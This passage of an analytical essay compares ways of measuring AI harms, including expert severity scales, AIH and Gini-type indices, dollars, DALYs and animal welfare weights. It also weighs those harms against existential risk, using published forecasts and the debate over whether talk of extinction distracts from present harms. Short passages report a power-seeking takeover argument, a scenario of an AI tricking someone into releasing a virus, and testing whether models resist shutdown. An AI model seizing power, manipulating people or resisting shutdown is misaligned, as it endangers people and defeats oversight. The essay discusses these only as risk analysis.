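| 5. Catastrophic | 2 million | 0% | 20% |
| **Average rating** | | **3.0** | **3.0** |
| **Expected deaths** | | **2,030** | **403,005** |

The average ratings are identical, but the pathogen has about 200 times as many expected deaths, almost all from the 20% chance of the worst level. If a catastrophe killed 100 million people instead of two million, the pathogen would have almost 10,000 times as many expected deaths as the software, and its average rating would still be 3.0. The top level has no upper limit and includes extinction, so no one can calculate expected deaths from the published percentages.

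The average fails because the levels are far from equally spaced. In the financial column, each threshold up to $10 billion is 100 times the one before. A risk with an even chance of costing $100,000 (level 2) or $1 billion (level 4) has an average rating of 3, which corresponds to a loss of between $1 million and $100 million, but its expected loss is about $500 million.

An average rating fairly summarizes how bad experts think the typical outcome would be. For a decision about rare disasters, the chance of the most severe level is more useful, and the full spread over the five levels is better than either. Saeri and colleagues publish this spread for each risk.

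### Whose judgement, and about what?

The experts may have been more worried about AI than most of their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues recruited them through invitations, referrals and a self-nomination form. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the team could track, 163 completed the survey. People who think AI is dangerous were presumably more likely to accept, and specialists in cyberattacks are likely to take that risk seriously. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America.

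They were also specialists in AI risk, with no record of accurate forecasts. Domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but one tournament only counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused about 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable with the survey's. The survey is safest to use for comparing risks with each other, and even then a small difference between two panels means little.

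The unequal anchors also affect the comparison. Saeri and colleagues suspect that a million deaths is easier to picture than a slow social change. If so, experts would give high ratings more readily to weapons than to slow changes such as the decline of a profession.

Some panellists were also unsure what to compare the harm with. One described a formula that estimates how well a patient's kidneys work. For some groups of patients the estimate is too high, so fewer of them get transplants, and some die waiting. Without the formula, doctors might use an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance doesn't cover. The panellist asked whether to count all the deaths or only those that the alternative would have prevented. The survey didn't specify which to count, and the choice could easily change a harm's rating by a whole level.

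The study also undercounts harm to animals, because the scale has no area for their suffering. Saeri and colleagues told experts to rate AI welfare using the column for human and civil rights, adjusting it where appropriate. Several replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned that its low ratings don't show that it is unimportant.

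The ranking was different when all the experts, whatever their speciality, simply chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, which fits the severity ratings well. But overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with 20th by severity. One reason may be that non-specialists also answered this question. Another may be that the severity scale gave experts no way to record concerns about psychological harm.

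Severity also doesn't measure how well people can protect themselves. A bank and a pensioner might both face substantial harm, but only the bank can hire a security team. The experts rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose models.

### Ranking without distances

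In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) proposed a score called AIH, which is meant to avoid the problem of unequal spacing by using only the order of the severity levels. To calculate it for one kind of harm, a researcher sorts the cases from least to most severe and draws a curve. For each level, the curve moves right by the share of cases at that level and goes up by one step. AIH is the area under the curve.

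Suppose there are M ranks, and f_k is the share of cases with rank k. The piece of the curve for rank k has width f_k and an average height of (k − ½)/M. Adding up the pieces gives

AIH = Σ f_k (k − ½) / M = (average rank − ½) / M

So AIH is the average rank on a different scale. Like any average of ranks, it treats the steps between levels as equal, although Vei and colleagues say that it makes no assumption about the distances between them. Moving 100 cases from rank 1 to rank 2 raises AIH as much as moving 100 from rank 4 to rank 5. The two risks in the example, the software and the pathogen, would have the same AIH.

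They support the score by showing that it agrees closely with the Criticality Index, a measure from cyber risk research. They also prove that a linear formula converts each into the other. The two therefore agree on any data, so their agreement is not evidence that either measures severity well.

### An order of victims

Vei and colleagues tried the score on 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC repository. The annotations recorded the type of harm and who suffered it, but not how bad it was. To get an order, they ranked nine groups of victims from least to most severe:

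1. artists and content creators
2. subjects
3. businesses
4. investors
5. workers
6. users
7. vulnerable groups
8. government and the public sector
9. the general public.

Political and economic harms had the highest AIH (0.85), physical and psychological harms had 0.73, and financial and business harms had the lowest (0.51). But these scores depend on who suffers a harm, not on how severe it is. If an AI-controlled machine killed a factory worker, the death would get rank 5, while a wasted afternoon in a government office would get rank 8. The marsh voles would have no rank because the data did not include the environment as a harmed party.

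Vei and colleagues describe their order as an illustration and invite other users to choose their own. Across all possible orders, they calculated that the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, and the score for financial harm from 0.35 to 0.67. Depending on the order, physical harm could therefore score well above or well below financial harm in the same data.

In another test, they swapped randomly chosen neighbouring groups in the order up to five times, and the ranking of harms barely changed. This is only limited evidence of stability, because five such swaps can reverse at most five of the 36 pairs that nine groups form. The test shows that the ranking holds up under small disagreements, such as whether investors belong above businesses. It doesn't show what would happen if the general public were placed near the bottom, as a critic might argue for because harms to everyone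 are often mild.

### Two scores that reverse each other

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has severity ratings for each incident, so it doesn't need a ranking of victims. Giudici and colleagues calculated AIH from its 1,498 incidents and showed how to apply indices based on Lorenz zonoids to these ratings. The statisticians Koshevoy and Mosler developed the theory of these indices in the 1990s to measure how unevenly several quantities are spread at once.

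The idea comes from the study of income. A Lorenz curve shows what share of all income goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on. The Gini index summarises the curve in one number, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person in a large population has all of it. A zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once, such as income and land.

In the AI data, the five positive severity levels take the place of people, and the quantities are the numbers of incidents of direct, indirect and inferred harm at each level. For every group of levels, the researchers calculate its share of the five levels and its share of the incidents for each type of harm. These shares are the coordinates of a point, and the zonoid is the smallest solid without dents that contains all the points. The index is higher when the incidents are spread more unevenly over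 the levels.

The table compares direct AIH with the main zonoid index, the relative distance-Gini. The formula above converts AIH to the average ratings, with six ranks for ratings from 0 to 5.

| Kind of harm | Direct AIH | Average direct rating | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.3701 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 1.37 | 0.3784 |
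| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 1.33 | 0.3870 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 1.14 | 0.4196 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 1.06 | 0.4500 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

Malicious content ranks first on AIH and last on the distance-Gini, and environmental harm ranks the other way round. The two rankings would be exact reverses if financial harm and differential treatment swapped places in one of them.

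The formula explains why:

R_D = (1 / 2dn²) Σ_i Σ_j √( Σ_s (a_is − a_js)² / ā_s² )

Here n is the number of severity levels (five), and d is the number of quantities (three). The number of incidents at level i for quantity s is a_is, and ā_s is the average number per level. The index is based on how much the number of incidents varies between levels.

Suppose 1,000 incidents are all rated 1 for direct, indirect and inferred harm. With five levels, the average is 200 incidents per level. Level 1 has five times the average for each type of harm, and the other four levels have none. The distance between level 1 and any other level is √(25 + 25 + 25), or about 8.66. The formula counts each of these four distances twice, so they sum to about 69.3. Dividing by 2 × 3 × 25 = 150 gives 0.462.

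Environmental harm has the highest score on the index, 0.4612, so nearly all its incidents must be at a single level. Its average rating of 1.00 indicates that this is level 1, which means negligible harm or none. The score is therefore high because almost no incident in the database damaged the environment. On the second zonoid index, the normalised volume-Gini, environmental harm scores 0.6584, close to the value of about 0.659 it would have if every incident were at one level.

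If all 1,000 incidents had a rating of 5 instead, the distance-Gini would still be 0.462. The formula uses the number of incidents at each level but not the order of the levels, so 1,000 catastrophes and 1,000 trivial cases get the same value. Giudici and colleagues rightly warn that a high value doesn't necessarily mean greater severity, more incidents or more victims. They also suggest that the indices can help identify harms that need closer attention, but the ranking is more likely to mislead than to help with that. A regulator who followed it would start with environmental and infrastructure harm, which rank first because the database has almost no serious cases of either.

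AIH does rise when ratings rise, but it mixes how bad a harm is with how often it appears among the incidents that editors record. Every incident receives a rating for every kind of harm, so a fake video that injures nobody still gets a 1 for physical harm. Adding 1,498 such videos to the database would lower the average rating for physical harm from 1.14 to 1.07, even though no injury would have become less serious. AIH ranks physical harm seventh out of ten, although that category contains the deaths.

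### Dollars

Money is the most familiar common unit. To value a death, economists often start from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. On that basis, the council would value preventing the heart patient's death at $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks and doesn't imply that the woman would sell her life for that amount.

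One way to value the leak is by the cost of responding to it, though this leaves out most of what matters about medical files. If protecting each patient from identity theft costs $200, the total for 5,000 patients is $1 million. That figure doesn't include the privacy a man loses when his employer learns that he has HIV, which identity protection can't restore.

The marsh is harder still to value. A water treatment plant to replace it might cost $3 million, but that figure covers only the loss to the village. To include the loss of the vole species, the council could ask people what they would pay to save it. If 200,000 local households would each pay $10, the marsh is worth $5 million including the plant, half as much as preventing the death. If the council asks two million households across the country and gets the same answer, the total is $23 million, more than twice as much as preventing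 the death. The ranking therefore depends on whom the council asks.

Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. If the 100,000 people were poor and could afford only $10 each, the same method would value a death among them at $1 million. A government can avoid this by using one figure for everyone, but that figure then depends on a judgement about equality as well as on what people would pay. Animals can't pay, so the method counts their suffering only if some human would pay to prevent it.

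Measuring harms in dollars works best when money can largely repair them. It is a reasonable way to compare a $9,000 theft with damage to a car, provided someone also records whether the $9,000 was all the victim had.

### Years of healthy life

Health researchers often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life, and the total for a disease or injury is

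DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a health problem × its disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If the heart patient dies at 50 and would otherwise have lived to 84, her death counts as 34 DALYs. If the leak leaves 400 patients with anxiety for six months, and the weight for this anxiety is 0.1, the harm amounts to 400 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 20 DALYs.

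This comparison is in some ways better than the one in dollars. A year of life counts the same for a rich person and a poor one, and the method can compare a death with an illness. It also makes the disagreement precise, because the leak would be as harmful as the death if 680 patients became anxious instead of 400, and a psychologist could at least say whether that is likely.

DALYs measure only harm to health. If nobody became ill because of the leak, it would cause 0 DALYs, even if thousands of strangers had read the files. A rigged election or a bank's refusal to give a woman a mortgage because of her ethnicity also causes 0 DALYs unless someone's health suffers. Harm to the marsh counts only if the villagers get sick. Comparing deaths by years of life lost is also controversial, because it counts the death of a 20-year-old as several times as bad as that of an 80-year-old.

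Adding weights for privacy, fairness and democracy would fill the gaps, but the result would no longer be a measure of health. Someone would also have to decide how many years of healthy life a fair election is worth, even though the unit was meant to provide that kind of comparison.

### Weights for other species

A similar method could include the voles. Some researchers propose welfare weights, which compare an animal's capacity for suffering and enjoyment with a human's. If the gap between a vole's best and worst experiences is a tenth as large as a human's, the weight is 0.1. A year of starvation for a vole would then count as much as a tenth of a year of comparable suffering for a human. If a species might not be sentient, researchers can multiply the weight by the probability that it is. A shrimp with a weight of 0.1 and a 30% chance of being sentient would have an adjusted weight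 of 0.03.

Suppose each of the 3,000 voles starves for five days. That is 15,000 days, or about 41 years, of vole suffering. It equals about five months of human suffering with a weight of 0.01, four years with a weight of 0.1, and 20 years with a weight of 0.5. All three weights are guesses, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one. Someone who goes by the number of neurons would choose a low weight, while someone who looks at how animals play, learn and react to pain might choose a much higher one.

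Whether death counts as a loss to the animals makes even more difference. If each vole would have lived for another six months, the marsh accident takes away 1,500 vole-years of life, which equals 150 human years at a weight of 0.1. That is more than four times the 34 years that the heart patient loses. If only the hunger counts, the harm to the voles is far smaller than the harm to her. Two people who use the same weight could therefore disagree about which harm is greater.

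Welfare weights also leave out the loss of the species. The total would be the same if the 3,000 voles belonged to a common species. The extinction therefore needs a separate entry, as does the villagers' loss of clean water.

Even so, guessing how much weight to give animals' suffering is sometimes better than leaving them out. A severity scale that omits their suffering effectively gives it a weight of zero, which few people who have seen a starving animal would defend. Using a range of weights, such as 0.01 to 0.5, shows readers how much depends on the choice and avoids the false confidence that a single number would give them.

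### Why a single total may not exist

Anyone who uses these units to compare harms assumes that there is a correct rate of exchange between a death, a breach of privacy and the loss of a species, even if nobody knows it. Some philosophers doubt that such a rate exists. They call two values incommensurable if no common unit can measure both.

In one argument, a council member has thought carefully about the leak and the death and believes that neither is worse. If they were exactly equally bad, leaking one more patient's file should make the leak worse than the death. But she doesn't think that one more file, or even ten more, would make it worse. So she doesn't believe that they are equally bad either.

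A critic can reply that she is only uncertain about how the harms compare. Someone who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher still won't be able to tell if one grows by a metre, yet both hills have a definite height. The argument can't rule this out, but it may matter little in practice, because a rate of exchange that nobody can find is of little use to the council.

A more practical objection is that the council has to choose anyway. If it spends its money on the marsh and the woman dies, it has treated the marsh as more important, whether or not it wrote down any weights. Writing them down would let voters check them and help the council stay consistent from year to year. This is a good reason for the council to explain its choice, but it doesn't show that one set of weights is correct, or that the council should use the same weights next year if the accidents are different.

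Correcting some of the worst inconsistencies doesn't require a common unit for different kinds of harm. If a health service spends $40 million to prevent one death in one hospital but refuses to spend $1 million to prevent one in another, it only has to compare deaths with deaths to correct the inconsistency.

### Reporting a profile

The alternative is to report each harm in its own terms and leave the columns separate. For the council's three accidents, with invented probabilities, a profile might look like this:

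| | Leaked files | Misranked patient | Drained marsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance next year | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Who suffers | 5,000 patients | One woman and her family | 3,000 voles, their species and a village |
| What they lose | Privacy, and for about 400 of them, six months of good mental health | Her life, about 34 years | The voles' lives after days of hunger, the species, the village's clean water |
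| Is repair possible? | Partly | No | For the water, but not for the voles or the species |
| Main uncertainty | How many strangers will read the files | Whether a nurse would notice the error | How much voles suffer |

Some comparisons need no weights. If another clinic has a 30% chance of leaking 10,000 files of the same kind, with the same prospects of repair, preventing that leak is more urgent than preventing the one in the table, because the other clinic's leak is at least as bad in every row.

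Where the rows conflict, the council can try different weights and see whether the order changes. The break-even point of 680 anxious patients is one example. If the death ranks first under every weight the members find reasonable, they can agree on that ranking without agreeing on a weight. If the order depends on which of those weights they use, they have to debate the choice of weight.

Surveys could use the same approach. Saeri and colleagues could have asked experts for a separate spread over the five levels in each of the ten areas of harm, which would have shown whether they feared deaths, financial losses or dictatorship. But the experts would have had to give ten answers for each risk and scenario instead of one, and the survey was already long. A reasonable compromise would be to ask about the separate areas only for the highest-rated risks.

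A profile also has weaknesses. It takes longer to read than a score, and a council that has already made up its mind can quote whichever row supports its decision. It may also look neutral when it isn't, because someone has to choose the rows. A profile without a row for animals would leave out the voles, as a single score might. Councils can limit these problems by fixing the rows before they see the cases and publishing which rows decided the choice. If this council chooses the hospital because the death is the most likely of the three accidents and can't be undone, people who care more about the marsh can see what the council gave up and argue for a different choice next year.

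## Weighing non-existential harms against existential risk

Humanity would survive all three of the city council's accidents. A government that funds AI safety work has a harder choice, because some applicants want to prevent frauds and misdiagnoses while others want to prevent human extinction. The usual way to compare these harms is by their expected losses.

### One million deaths against 8.2 billion

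Take a 20% chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills one million people. This is close to the Delphi panel's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks by 2030, though the panel's catastrophes also included financial and political ones. The expected number of deaths is

0.20 × 1,000,000 = 200,000

Extinction would kill everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people. A probability p of extinction gives the same expected number of deaths if

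p × 8,200,000,000 = 200,000

so p is about 0.000024, which is 0.0024% or 1 in 41,000. Anyone who thinks AI is more likely than that to kill everyone over the same period should, on this measure, consider extinction the larger risk. If the attack would kill ten million people, the break-even probability rises to 0.024%. Counting deaths covers only part of existential risk, since a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody would score zero.

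Spending money on the smaller risk can sometimes do more good. If $1 billion for vaccines lowered the chance of the attack from 20% to 19%, it would save 10,000 lives on average. To save as many, the same amount spent on preventing extinction would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.00012 percentage points, and nobody knows how to measure a change that small.

### Counting people who are not born yet

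The break-even probability falls quickly if the people who would have been born had humanity not gone extinct count too. The table assumes about 130 million births a year, roughly today's number, and counts each life that never begins as one death.

| Who counts | Lives lost in an extinction | Extinction probability equal to a 20% chance of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 billion | 0.0024% (1 in 41,000) |
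| Also the next 100 billion people (about 770 years of births) | 108 billion | 0.00018% (1 in 541,000) |
| Also the next 10 trillion people (about 77,000 years of births) | 10 trillion | 0.000002% (1 in 50 million) |

Some people reject the lower rows because they think somebody who never exists has lost nothing. Others count future people but give them less weight the later they live. With a discount of 1% a year, all future births count as about 13 billion lives, and the break-even probability is 0.0009%, close to the figure in the first row. But the same discount makes a life 500 years from now count for less than a hundredth of a life today, which is hard to justify if that person would suffer just as much.

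Counting future people also makes the million-death attack worse. If the attack raised the chance of extinction by only 1 in 100,000, perhaps by starting a war, the third row's assumptions would add 100 million lives to the expected loss, a hundred times the number killed directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats harms from existing systems as risk factors of this kind and calls for estimates of how likely each route to existential catastrophe is, without which a figure like 1 in 100,000 is a guess.

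### What the forecasts measure

The most obvious objection to the sum is that nobody knows the probability of extinction. Published forecasts differ widely, partly because they cover different outcomes.

| Forecast | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Domain experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| The same tournament | Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
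| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI researchers | The same as in 2023 | 10% |
| Survey before the Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, May to June 2026 | AI experts | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

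The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament before ChatGPT came out. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they had to assume that AI as capable as humans, or with similarly large effects, would arrive by 2070. Their original estimate was therefore low in large part because they doubted AI would improve that quickly, so it is a poor guide to what they would say today.

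*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The survey's main question, reprinted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects AI systems to take control but keep people alive could answer 30% to this question and close to zero to the tournament's question.

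The median doubled to 10% in the next survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, more than 18 months after researchers answered it. The mean was much higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

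Most attendees of a summit on existential risk chose to work on the subject because they think the risk is high, so their 25% figure is weak evidence of what other experts believe.

The newest comparable forecast is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a catastrophe that would kill at least 820 million people but that humanity could survive. Experts estimated its probability under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median estimates for a catastrophe in 2030 were 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one.

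These figures also show how much a non-existential disaster can matter even when extinction is possible. A 10% chance of 820 million deaths has an expected toll of 82 million, the same as a 1% chance of extinction if we count only people now alive. The two tolls can't simply be added, because an extinction would also meet the panel's definition.

Estimates by individuals are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there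 is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the three would not be meaningful because they differ in timeframe and conditions.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Some of the spread comes from how people handle small numbers. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The choice of format therefore determines whether extinction ranks far above or far below the million-death attack.

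People who have thought for a long time about existential risk from AI still disagree about how likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 experts and general forecasters with opposing views discuss their reasons. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the steps of the argument behind the higher estimates. In this argument, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but nobody works out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems become highly competent, gain power and use it in ways that are bad for people. A sceptic can doubt any step. It isn't clear, for example, that the goals would be bad for humans, or that competence beats every other kind of power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*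 (2026) challenges recent versions of the claim that AI systems would seek power, and argues that the level of policy interest in extinction needs an equally strong argument.

An AI system with the goal of killing everyone would still need a way to do it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that an AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that the attempt would more likely fail, because the sequence, the temperature and the order of the steps all have to be right. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Researchers cannot test extinction itself, but they can test some of the steps, such as whether a model resists attempts to shut it down.

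None of this tells a government which number to use. One reply is that uncertainty is no reason to treat the probability as zero. An official who gives a 90% weight to an estimate of 0.01% and a 10% weight to an estimate of 10% should use

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.009%

Nearly all of the result comes from the high estimate, even though she thinks it is probably wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the result depend on whose estimates she takes seriously at all. AI Impacts notes that no group has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

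The million-death comparison may be less sensitive to this than it looks. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, any five years would account for about 0.024%, ten times the break-even probability for people now alive. Extinction would be the smaller risk only if less than about 1/160 of that 0.38% fell in the five years in question. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is many decades away could well believe that.

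### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Another objection is that comparing expected lives saved gives different results depending on how many future people count. Suppose a health ministry can spend $10 million on correcting hospital models, which would save 5,000 patients for certain. A research group asks for the same $10 million and claims that its work would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If only people alive now count, the research saves about eight lives on average, and the ministry should correct the models. If the next 10 trillion people count, the research saves about 10,000, and by this method the ministry should fund it and let the patients die. A group with a weaker claim could get the money just by assuming a longer future.

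Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Most people find the conclusion absurd, especially because nobody could tell whether the research lowers or raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion.

Published estimates of the total risk from AI are far above one in a billion, as defenders of the calculation can point out, but the reduction in risk from a single grant is not. A better defence is to judge the whole programme. One vote rarely decides an election and one inspector rarely prevents a plane crash, but that is no reason to abolish elections or inspections. If nobody can credibly explain how a thousand such grants would make extinction noticeably less likely, the ministry has little reason to believe that one grant reduces the risk.

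The ministry could also ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a risk of 1 in 10,000 can be described as 200 separate routes to disaster, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, and the ministry would then ignore all of them. It would have to apply the threshold to the total risk and justify setting it at one in a million.

### What people harmed now can claim

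An expected-value calculation adds up small chances of death spread over billions of people, and the total can outweigh the certain deaths of a few. If lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 4 million costs as much as saving 1,000 heart patients, the calculation favours reducing the extinction risk, because that saves about 2,050 lives on average. Someone who compares people's claims one at a time would instead help the patients, because each of them would die without help, while everyone else would gain only a slightly better chance of survival.

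One answer is that everybody who died in an extinction would lose as much as a patient does. Most people also accept spending on seat belts, which give each driver only a small benefit, even when the money could have paid for an operation. The comparison is imperfect, because seat belts are practically certain to save some drivers, whereas work to prevent extinction will probably save nobody.

The sum fits some decisions much better than others. It can help a government decide how to spend money that it owes to nobody in particular, but it can't settle whether a hospital should compensate the woman whose heart attack its model misranked, because the hospital owes her compensation whatever else the money could buy. Similarly, a company that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity can't excuse this by also funding research on extinction.

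It also matters who weighs future harms against present ones, because those people are seldom the ones who would go without help. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy parties in the global North for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", though it doesn't dismiss existential risk. It cites Kenya, where misinformation campaigns did damage even before large language models existed. Counting future people doesn't require ignoring present harms like these.

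### Does talk of extinction distract?

Some critics object to the attention given to existential risk, which is a separate issue from how probable it is. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres hold that talk of extinction diverts concern from the people AI already harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gebru regards such talk as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that it encourages nations to race to develop AI and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate.

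Other critics describe how concern about existential risk might divert attention from present harms. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that debates about AI systems escaping control push aside the questions of who owns data, who gains from AI and who holds power. It also argues that these debates give industry insiders more authority, because only specialists seem able to judge an unprecedented threat. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that money goes to rules for systems that don't exist yet, and that people may come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

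On the other side, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) suggests that people should care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, saying that people should generally assume that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are false. On this view, someone who hears that AI could escape control becomes more willing to support regulating AI in general, including models that refuse people loans.

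AI researchers seem able to hold both concerns. In the survey with a median of 10%, 83% of respondents said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals, as Portfolio reports.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk about extinction distracts from AI's present harms. They list four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future systems. For each, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They found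 that politicians were still acting on present harms. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They conclude that the claims are largely unsupported, while accepting that some distraction is possible. Their examples are from 2023 and 2024. California has since passed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, so the veto is weaker evidence than it was. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics are unlikely to accept the analysis as neutral, though that doesn't make it wrong.

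Evidence about funding is limited. In August 2023, a few months after widespread news coverage of extinction warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. This suggests that the warnings didn't immediately cut off funding, but the 2023 grant might have been larger without them.

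### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance.

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US |
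| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US |

One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Across the studies, participants rated whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely it was in the next ten years, and how large its impact would be.

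Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. Belief that it could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3, though the Study 3 increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In every group in Study 3, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

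In Study 2, however, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for significance after correction. In Study 3, which was larger, the same rating was 0.11 points higher. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, which gives good reason to doubt a drop as large as the one in Study 2.

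The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show what happens to funding or law. A participant can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, while foundations and parliamentary committees have to divide limited money and time between risks such as loss of control and discrimination. The participants also read five headlines once, whereas officials may hear about extinction every week for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings weaken the case that existential warnings distract individuals, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. To find out, researchers would have to track budgets, grants and committee hours over several years and estimate what would have happened without the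 warnings.

Campaigners worried about extinction may gain from talking about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and argue that public concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they are about extinction. They think this is because people avoid thinking about their own death and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives.

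### Acting on shared ground

Stix and Maas proposed in 2021 that people worried about near-term and long-term risks should look for an "incompletely theorized agreement". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses this term for cases in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a patients' group and a researcher who fears extinction could both support a rule requiring hospitals to report every failure of an AI system, even if they disagree about how likely extinction is. The group might want the rule because failures injure patients, and the researcher because small failures could reveal how larger ones begin.

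Sætra and Danaher argued in 2023 that people should assess each risk separately from the politics around it. It is fair to ask whether a company benefits when its chief executive warns of extinction, but the answer doesn't show whether the warning is true. They feared that if the two camps kept fighting, nobody would manage either kind of risk properly.

Agreement of this kind works only for measures that help with both. Many don't:

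| Measure | Effect on non-existential harms | Effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting employees who report dangers | Exposes biased or faulty products | Exposes loss of control or hidden capabilities |
| Checking who orders DNA that could become a pathogen | Makes pandemics that humanity would survive less likely | Makes a pandemic that kills everyone less likely |
| Correcting a hospital model's data on women's heart attacks | Prevents injuries and deaths | Practically none |
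| Repaying victims of voice-cloning fraud | Repairs part of the loss | None |
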